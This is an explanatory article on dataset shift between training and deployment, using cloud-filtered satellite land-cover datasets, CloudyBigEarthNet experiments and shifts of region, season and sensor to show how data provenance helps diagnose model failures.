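# Dataset shift between training and deployment, and how data provenance helps diagnose it

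## What dataset shift and data provenance are

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. It can cause a model that scored well in testing to fail afterwards. For example, a land-cover classifier takes a satellite image and identifies what is on the ground, such as forest, pasture or town. Most datasets for this task that use images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites include only cloud-free ones, as Mobsite, Hostache and colleagues point out in *Not every day is a sunny day* (2025). But a relief agency mapping a flood cannot wait for clear skies, and clouds cover about 55% of the Earth's land surface at any given time, according to Stricker, Iwamura and Kise in *CBEN* (2026). When they tested classifiers trained on clear images on cloudy ones, average precision, a standard accuracy score, fell by 23 to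 33 percentage points.

Data provenance is the history of a dataset: where the data came from and how people selected, processed and labelled them. Here, the training images were limited to scenes with less than 1% cloud. A user who knows this has reason to expect problems with cloudy images before the model receives any.

A classifier of this kind is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. An engineer starts with a collection of examples, each of which pairs an input (an image) with a label (the correct answer). During training, a program adjusts the numbers until the function's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The engineer holds back part of the collection, called the test split, and checks how often the finished model is right on it. A benchmark is a test that many groups share so that they can compare their models. In deployment, someone runs the model on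 new inputs whose correct answers are not yet known. The deployment conditions are the place, time, weather, sensor, software and population in which this happens.

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) separates testing from deployment because test examples come with labels, while in deployment the label is typically missing when the model makes a prediction. A user therefore cannot simply count the errors in deployment.

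### Satellite images and land-cover labels

Optical satellites such as Sentinel-2 record sunlight reflected from the ground. An ordinary colour photograph has three channels (red, green and blue), while a Sentinel-2 image has 13, called spectral bands, which run from visible light into the infrared. The extra bands help to separate vegetation, water, bare surfaces and built-up land, as *Heterogeneous SAR-optical fusion for near-real-time land use and land cover mapping* (2026) explains. Radar satellites such as Sentinel-1 send out microwaves and measure what comes back, so they work at night and through cloud. But Sentinel-1 images have only two channels, and classifiers that use radar alone generally do worse than those that use optical images alone.

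Land-cover labels come from a fixed list of classes. BigEarthNet, the European collection that Stricker and colleagues started from, holds 549,488 pairs of optical and radar images and uses 19 classes. *LC-SLab* (2025) uses eight, taken from a European Union land survey: artificial land, cropland, woodland, grassland, shrubland, bare land, water and wetlands. Each processed Sentinel-2 image comes with an extra layer that marks which pixels show cloud, cloud shadow or a sensor defect. *LC-SLab* builds a cloud mask from this layer to remove those pixels, then combines the remaining pixels from a whole year of images into one clear composite.

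Labels in satellite data are also less closely tied to particular images than in most machine learning. Rolf, Klemmer and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mission Critical* that a land-cover label usually belongs to a place and a time, and that many different satellite observations could go with it. Someone building a training set can therefore choose a clear image to go with a forest label, even though a cloudy image of the same forest from the following week would fit the label equally well. The model's user often has no such choice, because the usual product is a map of an entire region, with a prediction for every pixel.

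### Three kinds of shift

Write x for an input and y for its label. The joint distribution P(x,y) gives the probability of each combination of image and label, and it factors in two ways:

P(x,y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

Dataset shift means that P(x,y), the joint distribution of images x and labels y, differs between training and deployment. P(x) is how often each kind of image occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the image. P(y) is how common each class is, and P(x|y) is how often each kind of image occurs within a class.

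The term "dataset shift" comes from the 2009 book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, which grew out of a 2006 conference workshop. The phenomenon already had many names, including "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points", which Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. They complained that the confusion made the literature hard to search, and recommended using "dataset shift" throughout. Their definitions of the separate kinds of shift are still a good guide.

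In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose 5% of the images are hazy in training and 50% are hazy in deployment. The correct label for a hazy image of a pine forest is still "forest", but half of the model's inputs are now of a kind that was rare in training.

Label shift, also called prior probability shift or target shift, is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. Suppose a certain dark-green signature appears in 20% of wetland images and 10% of grassland images, wherever they are taken. In a training set with equal numbers of the two classes, two thirds of the images with that signature are wetland, so "wetland" is the right guess. If the model is then used in a dry region with nine grassland images for every wetland one, wetland images with the signature make up 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of all images, and grassland images with it make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. Wetland's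 share of the images with the signature drops to 18%, and the right guess becomes "grassland".

Concept shift is a change in the correct label for the same input. For example, one mapping agency counts a young timber plantation as forest, and another counts it as cropland. A model trained on the first agency's labels makes systematic errors by the second agency's definition, even on identical images. Moreno-Torres and colleagues require P(x) to stay fixed in concept shift, which excludes the wetland case, where P(y|x) changed but the signature also became rarer. They call concept shift the hardest of the three.

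They also restrict covariate shift to problems where the input causes the label, and label shift to problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Land cover classification is of the second type, since the ground produces the image. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) drops the causal condition and defines covariate shift by the two probabilities alone. This looser definition is more convenient for satellite images because it covers the haze example.

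Full cloud is a harder case than haze. The support of a dataset is the range of inputs that occur in it, and a thickly clouded image lies outside the support of a clear-sky training set. The training data give no estimate of P(y|x) for such an image, so they can't be used to check whether the relation between image and label has stayed the same. A standard correction for covariate shift also fails. It weights each training example by P(x) in deployment divided by P(x) in training, so that rare but relevant examples count for more. Where P(x) in training is zero, there is no example to weight. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe the same difficulty in credit scoring, where a fixed rule decides which applicants enter the data, and call it censorship. A rule that discards every scene above a cloud threshold has the same effect. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution,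 and inputs from any other distribution are called out-of-distribution. The thickly clouded image is out-of-distribution, while a hazy image can be either, depending on the collection.

In practice, the kinds of shift usually occur together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought in 2012 that cases in which both factors of the joint distribution change were rarer than cases in which only one does, and they considered them impossible to solve. But both can change in their own example from remote sensing, where a classifier trained on one area in one season and then used elsewhere can meet a new mix of terrain and a new seasonal appearance. A cloud filter can also have two effects. It removes cloudy images, and it probably removes more of them from cloudy regions, so the land cover typical of those regions becomes scarcer in the training data. In the 2009 book, Amos Storkey gives a similar example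 from handwriting recognition, where people who clean the data discard illegible characters and may therefore remove some letters more often than others.

Pure label shift and pure covariate shift can coincide. If every kind of image belonged to exactly one class, a change in class frequencies would satisfy both definitions. When the two differ, the incoming data may not reveal which one has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish them. In the wetland example, a user without labels can observe only that the dark-green signature has fallen from 15% of images to 11%. If this is covariate shift, two thirds of those images are still wetland. If it is label shift, 18% are. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) also notes that estimates under the two assumptions tend to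 differ conspicuously, and it analyses a broader model that contains both as special cases. Even with that model, a user would still need to know how the training images came to be half wetland.

### Why a random test split hides the mismatch

People usually make a test split by shuffling the collection and setting a portion aside, so the training and test sets come from the same distribution. If the collection has almost no cloud, both sets will have almost none, and a larger collection of the same kind only makes the estimate of clear-sky accuracy more precise. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the result of such a test as a guarantee about average performance on future data from the training distribution. The guarantee doesn't extend to data from other distributions. They also trained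 models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the starting values. The models scored about equally on held-out data but performed differently on stress tests, which probe a model with shifted or specially designed inputs. A user who picks a model by its held-out score may therefore be choosing more or less at random when it comes to how well the model will work in deployment.

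Random splits also make satellite models look more accurate than they are because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a randomly chosen test pixel nearly always has a similar pixel close by in the training set. *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?* (Young, 2026) proved that an image of n × n pixels, in which the resemblance persists over r pixels, holds on the order of n²/r² independent samples. For a Sentinel-2 scene of 100 million pixels, with r between 20 and 50, that is roughly 40,000 to 250,000 samples. In a simulation with r at 70, the error on randomly held-out pixels was about 2.8 percentage points lower than the error on fresh images. This difference shrank with distance from the training area and disappeared at about r pixels.

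The common remedy is to hold out whole blocks of territory. *CITYREP* (2026), a benchmark for predicting properties of cities, compared block splits with random splits and found higher scores under random splits for most tasks and models, with the largest inflation for densely sampled quantities such as population. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) cites an objection by Wadoux and colleagues that spatial hold-outs can be too pessimistic about a map's accuracy when the reference points are a proper probability sample. The Kathmandu study reports results from both methods as bounds on the true performance. That seems reasonable for a map of the sampled area, but the block result is more relevant for a model that will be used in a new region.

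Neither method helps with cloud. The BigEarthNet split that Stricker and colleagues used already takes location into account, but its test images are as clear as its training images, so it can expose a mismatch in location but not in weather. The test set would also need images taken in different weather, and somebody has to know that these are missing before they can collect them.

### Provenance, documentation and metadata

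That knowledge has to come from the data's provenance, which is its history, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Provenance is easy to confuse with dataset documentation and metadata. Dataset documentation is a written account, for people to read, of a dataset's provenance, contents and intended uses. Metadata are machine-readable fields attached to a dataset or to a single item in it, such as date, sensor and cloud percentage.

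BigEarthNet's provenance is that its compilers chose Sentinel scenes over Europe, dropped those with more than 1% cloud, and took the labels from an existing European land-cover map. Its documentation is the published description of these steps. Its metadata include an identifier, a location and an acquisition date for each image, which let Stricker and colleagues search the European Space Agency's archive for cloudy images of the same places at nearly the same dates. From the documentation alone, they could have learned that cloudy images were missing, but they could not have found matching ones.

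Usage of the term "provenance" varies. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposes a standard set of questions for documenting datasets, and says that its datasheets are not intended for "data provenance or version tracking". The pairing suggests a narrow sense of provenance, the tracing of data through successive versions. Many of the questions concern provenance in the wider sense, since they ask about the sampling strategy, the instruments and any removal of items.

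The wider sense is the one that helps with diagnosis, as the wetland puzzle shows. Storkey notes that people often balance a training set on purpose, by discarding examples of the common classes until all classes are equally frequent. If the documentation records that the compilers did this with wetland and grassland, the user knows that the even split came from their decision and not from the landscape. The change is then label shift, provided that each class looks the same in the new region, and the user can correct for it simply by keeping P(x|y) from the training data and replacing P(y) with the local class frequencies. With the same incoming images as before, the user can now settle on 18%.

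## How leaving out cloudy images makes a satellite classifier fail

### How cloudy images drop out of the training data

Satellite archives are full of cloudy images, and dataset builders leave most of them out when they download data. *Spatial and Temporal Distribution of Clouds Observed by MODIS* (King, Platnick and colleagues, 2013) estimates that clouds cover 55% of land and about 67% of the whole globe, based on 12 years of observations from one satellite and nine from another. According to NASA's *Cloudy Earth*, 30% of skies over land are completely clear, so a builder who can wait will eventually find a clear image of most places.

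The filter usually uses a single number, the percentage of cloud across a whole image. Sentinel-2 images come in tiles of 100 by 100 kilometres, each with one such percentage. *DeepSatData* (2021), a set of scripts for building satellite datasets, downloads the least cloudy tiles first. According to its documentation, a cloudy tile may still show a small area clearly, but a clear tile is more likely to.

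In *BigEarthNet*, Sumbul, Charfuelan and colleagues (2019) built the original dataset from 125 tiles with less than 1% cloud, which they cut into 590,326 patches, each 1.2 kilometres across. They looked through the patches, found that snow, cloud or cloud shadow completely covered 70,987 of them (12%), and advised users to leave those out too. Because the tiles had so little recorded cloud, most of these patches presumably showed snow, or cloud that the automatic count had missed. The cloud limit also changed the mix of seasons. Winter tiles are cloudier, and the dataset has 117,156 patches from winter compared with 189,276 from spring.

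SSL4EO-S12 is a larger, unlabeled collection that researchers use for pretraining, a first round of training before a model learns its actual task. To build it, Wang, Braham and colleagues (2022) picked random locations near the world's 10,000 most populous cities. For each, they looked for a tile with less than 10% cloud near each of four dates spread over the year. If any of the four was missing, they dropped the location and drew another. A place with a long rainy season can therefore lose all its images, including the clear ones from the dry season. Their paper, *SSL4EO-S12*, lists geographical bias from cloud filtering among the dataset's limitations. *Rank-based Geographical Regularization* (Burgert, Hackel and colleagues, 2026) also names high cloud cover as a source of sampling bias in satellite data.

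Stricker and colleagues found similar rules in two other pretraining collections, which limit cloud cover to 20% and 30%. Even Sen1Floods11, a dataset for detecting floods, leaves out cloudy images, although floods and clouds tend to occur together.

Dataset builders have sensible reasons for leaving out cloudy images. Nobody can label ground that a cloud hides, and labelling radar images takes expert knowledge. A model that receives only optical images can learn false associations from cloudy ones, because the label describes the ground while the pixels show the cloud. Models also score higher on clear images. But the difficulty of labelling is a weak reason to filter BigEarthNet, whose labels came from an existing map, and no reason to filter pretraining collections, which have no labels.

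### What cloud and cloud shadow do to an image

Thick cloud blocks light from the ground and reflects sunlight to the satellite, creating a bright patch that resembles snow in visible light. Cloud shadow reduces the light reaching the ground, so less reflects back, and the dark pixels resemble water or burned land. Thin cloud leaves the ground partly visible but reduces its contrast.

In *Explaining the Effects of Clouds on Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, Gawlikowski, Ebel and colleagues (2022) measured these changes on pairs of clear and cloudy Sentinel-2 images from around the world, with both images in a pair taken in the same season of the same year. Clouds raised the average brightness of the spectral bands and greatly widened the spread of values within each class, so the classes overlapped more. Clouds also interfered with preprocessing. Before classification, software routinely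 rescales each band using the mean and spread of the training images. Statistics from clear images don't fit cloudy ones, so the rescaled values fall outside the range the model was trained on.

Gawlikowski and colleagues trained five networks on clear images only. Average accuracy was between 0.61 and 0.75 on clear test images and between 0.26 and 0.32 on the cloudy versions. To see why, they used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. In one cropland scene, clouds covered only 19% of the image, but their shadows turned much of the rest into a dark, even surface, which the network classified as water. In another scene, cloud hid most of a body of water and left a few buildings visible at the edge. The network classified this scene as urban with 86% confidence, close to its 90% confidence in the correct class on the clear image. Small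 scattered clouds gave a uniform grassland so much contrast that the network classified it as cropland. A thin, even veil of cloud made a savanna look like water.

The errors tend to favour cropland. The share of forest scenes that the network got right fell from 76% to 24%, while the share it labelled as cropland rose from 1% to 25%. It labelled cloudy grassland as cropland 48% of the time, twice as often as it labelled it correctly. A map produced from such images would overstate cropland, and averaging over a large area would not remove the error. Cloud percentage is also an imperfect guide to the damage because it doesn't count shadow, as the cropland scene shows.

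### The CloudyBigEarthNet experiment

The networks in that study had never trained on cloudy images, so their results can't show how much of the loss better training data would prevent. Stricker and colleagues designed CloudyBigEarthNet to find out. They started from the second version of BigEarthNet, which *reBEN* (2024) describes. This version has newer labels, excludes tiles that failed quality checks, and separates training and test images geographically.

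For each tile, they looked up how cloudy that place usually is in that month in a global dataset compiled from many years of observations. They then searched the European Space Agency's archive for the Sentinel-2 image closest in date whose cloud cover was within about one standard deviation of that average. They cut the new tiles into the same patches as the old ones. The new tiles average 65% cloud cover and range from 17% to 99%, so some patches are completely white and others almost clear.

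The cloudy patches kept the labels of the clear ones. Stricker and colleagues call these labels static because land cover changes slowly. *BigEarthNet-MM* (2021), the version of the dataset that added radar, had already given each radar image the label of its paired optical image. CloudyBigEarthNet reuses those radar images unchanged.

All the models received 12 optical bands and two radar channels together as a single input. Stricker and colleagues pretrained them on SSL4EO-S12, which has little cloud, with three self-supervised methods. These are methods that create their own exercises from unlabelled images:

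- **MoCo v2** makes two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping or blurring it. It trains the network to describe the two copies similarly and to describe other images differently. For comparison, it keeps a long queue of earlier images.
- **MoCo v3** works on the same principle but compares only images that are processed at the same time, so it needs very large batches. The batches here were small, which may explain its lower scores.
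- **The masked autoencoder** hides 70% of the small squares that make up an image and trains the network to fill them in.

Stricker and colleagues then fine-tuned each pretrained network, giving it a second round of training on labelled images. They did this separately with the clear images and the cloudy ones, and tested both resulting models on both kinds of image. The scores are average precision, which has a maximum of 100 and is high when a model ranks the classes present in an image above the absent ones.

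| Pretraining | Fine-tuned on | Clear test images | Cloudy test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | clear | 79.6 | 51.5 |
| MoCo v2 | cloudy | 75.3 | 72.5 |
| MoCo v3 | clear | 60.9 | 37.1 |
| MoCo v3 | cloudy | 54.8 | 54.3 |
| Masked autoencoder | clear | 73.7 | 40.4 |
| Masked autoencoder | cloudy | 69.7 | 69.1 |

### How much of the loss comes from the training data

A model can do badly on cloudy images because the cloud hides information or because the model never learned to deal with cloud. Testing both models on both kinds of image helps to separate the two. Write A(clear, cloudy) for the score of a model trained on clear images and tested on cloudy ones, and likewise for the other combinations. The total loss then splits into two parts:

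A(clear, clear) − A(clear, cloudy) = [A(cloudy, cloudy) − A(clear, cloudy)] + [A(clear, clear) − A(cloudy, cloudy)]

The first bracket is the loss that training on matching data recovers, and the second is the loss that remains. MoCo v2 loses 28.1 points in total, of which 21.0 are recoverable and 7.1 remain. MoCo v3 recovers 17.2 of 23.8 points, and the masked autoencoder 28.7 of 33.4. The mismatch between training and use therefore caused between 72% and 86% of the loss, and a user could have avoided that part with the same satellites and the same kind of network.

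Even on clear test images, the cloud-trained MoCo v2 model scores 4.3 points below the clear-trained one, so most of the remaining 7.1 points is not due to information that cloud destroys. The other 2.8 points are the drop in the cloud-trained model's score from clear to cloudy images. Stricker and colleagues think that training on cloudy images makes a model rely more on radar, which would explain why it does slightly worse under clear skies. A model that uses the optical bands less also loses less when cloud covers them, so even the 2.8-point drop is hard to read as a measure of lost information.

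The recoverable part is also uncertain, and may be larger than 21 points. The models were trained on cloudy images only during fine-tuning, after pretraining on nearly clear ones, and Stricker and colleagues did not search extensively for the best training settings. They suggest including cloudy images in pretraining as a next step.

The comparison also assumes that only cloud differs between the two sets of images. The cloudy images were taken an average of nine days before or after the originals, and up to 40 days in some cases. In that time, a farmer can harvest a field, or snow can fall. The gap between optical and radar images also grew from less than a day to about nine days. Some of the 28 points may come from these differences. The labels are probably a minor problem, since one land-cover map was already used to label images taken over a whole year, and the cloud-trained models could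 hardly have scored so well if many labels had been wrong.

A more serious limit is that BigEarthNet covers ten European countries, from Portugal to Finland, none of which has the months of unbroken cloud found in parts of the tropics. The scores are also averages over patches with every degree of cloud cover. If the models trained on clear images score above 51.5 on the nearly clear patches, they must score below it on the heavily clouded ones.

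### Simulated clouds

Painting clouds onto clear images avoids the gap in dates, because the ground, date and label stay the same. Mobsite and colleagues did this with DFC2020, a dataset that gives a land-cover class for every pixel. Their program drew random ellipses, distorted them into cloud-like shapes and filled them with pixel values from a completely overcast Sentinel-2 image of north-eastern Brazil. The clouds covered up to 70% of each image. The team trained two standard networks, U-Net and DeepLabV3, with and without these clouds. They scored the maps by mean intersection over union, which is the area where a class's predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area the two cover, and averaged over classes.

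| Network and inputs | Clear-trained, clear test | Clear-trained, cloudy test | Cloud-trained, clear test | Cloud-trained, cloudy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, optical | 47.8 | 15.4 | 35.4 | 28.4 |
| U-Net, optical and radar | 51.6 | 17.4 | 51.3 | 47.7 |
| DeepLabV3, optical | 39.2 | 15.8 | 45.6 | 43.5 |
| DeepLabV3, optical and radar | 43.2 | 14.2 | 45.7 | 45.7 |

When the inputs include radar, the results follow the same pattern as in CloudyBigEarthNet. U-Net loses 34.2 points under cloud, and training on cloudy images recovers 30.3 of them. The two test sets differ only in cloud, so the gap in dates can't be the main reason for the losses Stricker and colleagues found.

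After training on cloudy images, DeepLabV3 more than recovers the points it lost to cloud. It scores 45.7 on cloudy test images, while the clear-trained version scores 43.2 on clear ones, so the remainder in the equation is −2.5 points. Adding cloud can't add information about the ground, so the remainder can't be a measure of lost information. The painted clouds probably improved the network in general by making the training images more varied. DeepLabV3 also did better on clear images after training on cloudy ones, and U-Net with radar lost only 0.4 points there. The drop of four to six points that Stricker and colleagues found on clear images may therefore be avoidable.

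Painted clouds also have weaknesses. Here they were all thick clouds taken from a single overcast image, and the procedure added no shadows, although shadow caused some of the most striking errors that Gawlikowski and colleagues reported. The same program also made both the training and test clouds. A model trained on that program's clouds may do less well with real ones, so the recovery would probably be smaller outside this experiment. Stricker and colleagues raise a similar objection to artificial clouds in general, saying that they do not follow the patterns of natural ones.

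Simulation makes it easy to compare many models. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for a simple classifier to use. Eight were geospatial foundation models, pretrained on large amounts of satellite or aerial imagery for use in many tasks. The simulated clouds had shadows and came in five grades, from about 20% of pixels to full cover. Mean accuracy over four datasets was 0.84 on clear images, 0.34 at the third grade and 0.15 at the fifth. Encoders pretrained on satellite images were no more stable than those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

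The ranking of the encoders also changed. Its correlation with the clear-sky ranking was 0.39 at the third grade, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With only 16 encoders this figure is imprecise, but the correlation fell as the cloud thickened, and other kinds of image damage had the same effect. D'Amour and colleagues' warning about choosing models by held-out score therefore applies to cloudy regions too.

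### Why radar and masked pretraining did not help

The clear-trained models in CloudyBigEarthNet had radar images of every scene, and radar passes through cloud. They failed because their training had not required them to use it. Wang, Braham and colleagues measured how much radar adds on the original BigEarthNet. With a pretrained network and all the labels, radar alone scored 79.5, optical images alone 85.1, and the two together 85.2. A network trained from scratch gained only 0.2 points from radar. Radar evidently holds much of the same information as optical images, but when the optical images are clear, a model can classify scenes almost as well without it.

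Under cloud, a model trained only on clear images does worse than one with no optical images. In the DFC2020 experiment, U-Net scored 38.9 with radar alone. With optical images added, the clear-trained version scored 17.4 on cloudy scenes. It classified the bright cloud pixels as if they showed the ground, rather than relying on radar. After training on cloudy images, the same combination scored 47.7, well above radar alone, so the optical images were still useful once the network had learned when to discount them.

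Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Scene Classification in Cloudy Image Scenarios*, call this problem modality imbalance, meaning that a model with two kinds of input learns mainly from the easier one. To correct it, they train one helper model on optical images and another on radar, and use both to teach a combined model. They weight each helper's teaching by the other helper's confidence divided by its own. If the optical helper is twice as confident as the radar helper, the optical helper gets a weight of 0.5 and the radar helper a weight of 2. On real cloudy images from Hunan province in China, the combined model reached 68.0% accuracy, against 60.5% for the best radar-only method they tried.

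The masked autoencoder had the largest loss of the three methods, at 33.4 points, even though it practises filling in missing parts of an image and a cloud also hides part of an image. Stricker and colleagues suggest two explanations but tested neither. The first is that masking hides small squares at random, so some of every region stays visible, while a cloud hides a whole connected area. The second is that satellite images often contain several land-cover classes, so a cloud can hide the only example of one of them. Masking also differs from cloud cover in what the encoder receives. During pretraining it receives only the visible squares, whereas a cloudy square reaches it as an ordinary input, with nothing to mark it as missing.

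### Cloud removal and retraining

Another possible remedy is to remove the clouds from the images and leave the classifier unchanged. Cloud-removal software reconstructs the ground under a cloud from the surrounding pixels, from radar or from images taken on other days. Gawlikowski and colleagues cite work in which this made models more robust. Wang, Xiao and colleagues had less success when they compared classifying cloudy images directly with removing the clouds first. On simulated clouds, removal lowered accuracy from 47.0% to 42.5% for a classifier first trained on one collection of aerial photographs, and left it almost unchanged, at about 55%, for a classifier first trained on another. On the real clouds from Hunan, where cloud covered about 70% of the images, removal lowered accuracy from 36.7% to 22.6% with the first classifier and from 36.3% to 23.7% with the second.

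They attribute the decline to leftover cloud and false detail in the reconstructed images. Their removal model had only 20 pairs of cloudy and clear images to adapt to the new region with, so one with more pairs might have done no harm. But the shortage is realistic, because clear images are scarce in the regions that most need cloud removal. A reconstruction can also be out of date. If the software fills a gap in a flood image using an image from the week before, the result may show dry fields where there is now water.

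Retraining on cloudy images is better supported by evidence, provided that someone can obtain labels for them. Gawlikowski and colleagues doubted that this would be practical for most users. CloudyBigEarthNet shows that it can take little effort when the labels describe something that changes slowly, because a user can reuse the old labels with newly downloaded images. The retrained model may perform worse on clear days, so whether it is the better choice overall depends on how often the region is cloudy. For MoCo v2, a user could also keep both models and choose between them for each image according to its cloud cover.

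Reusing labels does not work for the relief agency that needs a flood map. Water can spread or drain away within days, so the label from a clear image may be wrong for a cloudy image taken a week later. Painted clouds, despite their flaws, are more useful here because the label still comes from the same date as the image. The agency can take a clear image of a past flood with its correct label, paint clouds over part of the image and train on the result.

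## Changes of place, season, sensor and processing software

Cloud is one of several conditions that can differ between training and use. A classifier may also receive images from another continent, season or satellite, or from the same satellite after its operator has updated the processing software. These differences can be harder to notice than cloud because the images still look normal to a person.

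### Place

Moving a model to a new region usually changes both how common each class is and what it looks like. Africa has more desert than Europe, and its grasslands differ in colour and texture from European ones. Correcting for the new class frequencies, as in the wetland example, would fix only part of the mismatch.

Hu, Robinson and Dilkina (2021), in *Model Generalization in Deep Learning Applications for Land Cover Mapping*, measured how accuracy changes between continents, using 252 Sentinel scenes from six continents. They trained one network on each continent, holding back a fifth of its scenes, and then tested it on those scenes and on every other continent. On average, the six networks classified 68% of pixels correctly on their home continent and 52% elsewhere. The European network fell from 79% in Europe to 51% in Africa. (The paper's running text gives 71% and 42%, a similar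 drop.) The North American network was an exception, with 53% at home and 67% in Europe, but its home test had only about 11 scenes, and accuracy varied widely from scene to scene. The labels were also rough, because they came from a global map with 500-metre cells that is only about 81% accurate.

To look for a cause, Hu and colleagues sorted all the images into 16 groups by their average brightness in ten spectral bands. Two desert groups occurred almost only in Africa and Asia, while a group that looked like rainforest was especially common in South America. Australia's mix was unlike any other continent's, and four of the five networks trained on other continents scored lowest there.

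Since then, researchers have hoped that pretraining on images from the whole world would reduce the problem. *MMEarth-Bench* (Gordon, Belongie and colleagues, 2026) tested this by holding out all of Africa, where field measurements are scarce and people often have to rely on models trained elsewhere. Its five tasks are to predict biomass, three soil properties, and which of 100 mammal species occur in a place. Gordon and colleagues fine-tuned eight pretrained models on labels from the rest of the world. On four of the five tasks, the models did clearly worse in Africa than on a random test set from the other continents.

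Biomass was the exception, and its models transferred better. More uniform data may explain this, although the benchmark didn't test it. The biomass labels all came from one NASA instrument, and the team sampled them about evenly across the world's main vegetation zones, while the soil labels came from a compilation of field measurements. The models tended to underestimate high values of biomass, soil nitrogen and soil carbon, which were rare in the data. They would therefore predict less accurately in a region where such values are common, even if its landscape resembled those in the training data.

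For comparison, Gordon and colleagues trained a network from scratch on all 12 kinds of data in the benchmark, including radar, elevation and climate. This gave it an advantage, since each pretrained model could use only the kinds of data it had been pretrained on. With all the training labels, the network ranked first of ten models on the random test set. In Africa it ranked fourth, behind three pretrained models, so pretraining probably helped somewhat where there were no training labels. On some of the soil tasks, pretrained models did worse in Africa with several kinds of data than with optical images alone, perhaps because they had learned relationships that held only on the other continents.

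Changing the training method has not solved the problem either. *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification Under Spatial Domain Shift Across Geographic Regions* (Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli, 2026) introduced a dataset called DSGR to test domain generalisation methods, which try to learn patterns that hold in every region. The recent methods all performed about equally poorly. Ordinary training was highly competitive when it started from CLIP, a general model pretrained on images and captions.

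### Season and year

Hu and colleagues repeated their experiment with one network per season and found that changing the season had a smaller effect than changing the continent, even though deciduous forests lose their leaves and fields can go from crops to bare soil. They write that accuracy was generally highest in the season a network was trained on, but their table hardly supports this. Average accuracy was 54% in both the training season and the other seasons, and only the summer network did best in its own season. The tests in the training season each used so few scenes that the experiment could easily have missed a loss of several points.

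The result is still plausible for broad classes such as forest and water. Each seasonal network's training scenes came from all six continents, so they covered a great variety of landscapes, including places that are warm in January. A network that maps individual crops might depend much more on the date.

*Satellite Image Time Series Semantic Change Detection* (2024) also compared changes of place with changes of time, using two datasets of repeated images. Moving to new places reduced mean intersection over union by an average of 31.9% on one dataset and 10.5% on the other. Moving to a new period left the land-cover maps about as accurate as before, but the models were clearly worse at detecting where land had changed. This is probably because a change map compares two dates, so an error on either date can create a false change or hide a real one. Testing only the individual maps would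 miss this problem. Larger models did better in familiar places but made no significant difference to the land-cover maps of new ones.

### Sensor

Two satellites can record different numbers for the same ground. Sentinel-2's blue band is centred on a wavelength of 492 nanometres and has pixels 10 metres wide, while Landsat 9's is centred on 482 nanometres and has pixels 30 metres wide. Sensors also differ in noise, and even two copies of the same instrument can differ because of small manufacturing variations or gradual drift.

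Models for a new satellite face dataset shift from the start, because there is no archive of its images to train them on. The European Space Agency's small satellite Φ-Sat-1 carried a network called CloudScout, which decided whether an image was too cloudy to send to Earth. Its developers trained it before launch on images from Sentinel-2. They required at least 85% accuracy, with clear images misclassified as cloudy making up at most 1.2% of all images.

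In *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection*, Du, Doan and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of transfer on the ground. They trained CloudScout and a larger network, ResNet50, on Sentinel-2 images and tested them on Landsat 9. One version of each network used three spectral bands, and another used the eight bands the two satellites share. The last two columns show each type of error on Landsat 9 as a percentage of all images.

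| Network | Bands | Accuracy, Sentinel-2 | Accuracy, Landsat 9 | Clear images called cloudy | Cloudy images called clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudScout | 3 | 92.1 | 66.4 | 0.8 | 32.8 |
| CloudScout | 8 | 92.4 | 52.0 | 48.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50 | 3 | 93.1 | 90.8 | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| ResNet50 | 8 | 93.8 | 56.8 | 43.2 | 0.0 |

The same change of sensor caused opposite errors. With three bands, CloudScout missed cloud in a third of the images and would have sent many useless pictures to Earth. With eight bands, it labelled clear images cloudy so often that the satellite would have discarded much, perhaps all, of its good data. None of the four networks met both requirements for Φ-Sat-1. On Sentinel-2 images, however, their accuracies were within two points of each other, so a test on that satellite could not have shown which one would transfer best.

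The experiment changed more than the sensor. The Landsat images showed different places, their cloud labels came from a different source, and each covered about 15 kilometres of ground instead of 10, so clouds of the same size looked smaller. But the same differences applied to the three-band ResNet50, which lost only 2.3 points, so the other five bands (green, red and three in the short-wave infrared) must account for most of the eight-band networks' collapse. Du and colleagues did not find out which of the five was responsible. All four networks lost between 7 and 33 points when trained on Landsat 9 and tested on Sentinel-2, and the eight-band versions again lost more.

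Retraining on labelled images from the new sensor largely solved the problem. Du and colleagues retrained a quarter of the weights in the eight-band CloudScout network on labelled Landsat images, and its accuracy rose from 52% to 90%. Methods that adapted the network using only unlabelled Landsat images reached at most 64%.

Engineers can also reduce the mismatch before launch. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) describes compact models for two space missions, Kanyini and IMAGIN-e. The team pretrained them on Landsat and Sentinel-2 images that had been processed with a common procedure to make their values comparable. They used only red, green, blue and near-infrared, the four bands that the new sensors shared with the old ones. This discards any information in the other bands, but the results with Landsat 9 suggest that extra bands can worsen performance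 on a new sensor.

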